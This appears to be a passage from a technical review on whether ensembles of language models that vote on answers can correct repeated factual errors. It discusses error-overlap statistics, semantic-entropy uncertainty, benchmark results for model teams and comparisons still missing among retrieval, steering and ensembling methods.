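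### Outvoting a repeated error

When a model repeats an error, a second model can break the repetition by answering the question correctly. Simhi and colleagues found a similarity of 0.09 to 0.16 between two models' errors on facts both models knew. At that similarity, if each model made 100 errors, about 17 to 28 would be on the same questions. The second model would correctly answer the other questions that the first got wrong.

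The paper describes the similarity as a share of all the questions that both models know, but errors on known facts are too rare to produce the reported values. The values make sense only as shared errors divided by all errors made by at least one of the two models. They are low but still above chance, since two models that each made unrelated errors on 10% of the questions would have a similarity of about 0.05.

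The second model doesn't always know the fact either. The sets of facts that two models knew had a similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. If both sets are the same size, the second model doesn't know roughly 10% of the facts the first model knows on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions.

Till and colleagues combined models by voting. They divided a fixed number of samples equally among the models in a team, chose the answer with the most votes, and measured the team's uncertainty by the semantic entropy of all the answers.

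Suppose three models each answer the Java Trench question 13 times. The first always names the Pacific, and the other two always name the Indian Ocean. Alone, the first model would give a wrong answer with an entropy of 0. The team gives the right answer by 26 votes to 13, but its entropy is

−(1/3 × ln 1/3 + 2/3 × ln 2/3) ≈ 0.64

A system with a strict cut-off might therefore withhold the corrected answer. If the team had only two of these models and they disagreed, the vote would be tied, and the team could flag the question but not settle it.

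The experiment used 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and 11 sets of questions. These included school mathematics, graduate-level science, eight subjects from the MMLU exam benchmark, and TruthfulQA. Each team produced about 40 answers per question. For comparison, every member also answered alone with the same total number of samples, so a team could not win just by sampling more. The changes relative to the team's best member were:

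| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 586 teams of strong, similar models: average change | +1.3% | +1.8% | +2.8% |
| Share of these teams that improved | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 random teams: average change | +0.2% | −4.0% | +0.2% |
| Share of these teams that improved | 66% | 8% | 59% |

The best member is a demanding baseline because developers often don't know in advance which model will do best. Compared with the median member, the strong teams gained 3.7% in accuracy and 5.6% in AUROC. Random teams seem to do badly on AUROC because weak members often disagree with correct answers, which raises the entropy of answers that should look certain.

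Till and colleagues looked at how entropy was distributed in one team of weaker models, but did not score repeated errors separately. The team's AUROC was 0.66, below its best member's 0.69, but a larger share of the team's most consistent answers was right. Other randomly chosen teams showed a similar pattern. This suggests that different models seldom repeat the same false answer, as Tan and colleagues also found when they compared a Qwen model with a Llama model.

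The large and reliable improvement in AURAC among strong teams supports the same conclusion. But part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many repeated errors the teams removed.

Voting can reject correct answers about rare facts. If only one model in the team gives the right answer and several others give the same wrong one, the wrong answer wins. Till and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stronger or more confident models, but weighting by confidence could also give more weight to a confident error.

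### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies uses a single consistency-based score to rank retrieval, steering and combined models. The CM-Score ranking covers only certainty methods, prompts and probes. Ganesh and colleagues applied their three classes to retrieval. Till and colleagues measured agreement across samples and models without rewording the questions.

In a joint test, researchers could record one model's stable and confident errors before applying any method. They would then count how many of those errors each method corrected, withheld or replaced with another false answer, and how many right answers it spoiled. For combined models, they would have to choose which model's errors to count, because the models differ in which facts they get right. Retrieval would need a comparison with irrelevant documents, just as null-shot prompting needs one with an irrelevant change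 of wording.

The choice of which errors to count would also affect the ranking. The CM-Score excludes facts the model never learned, where retrieval should have its greatest advantage over steering. A score that counted every stable error would probably favour retrieval more, since steering corrected at most about 7% of errors on unknown facts.
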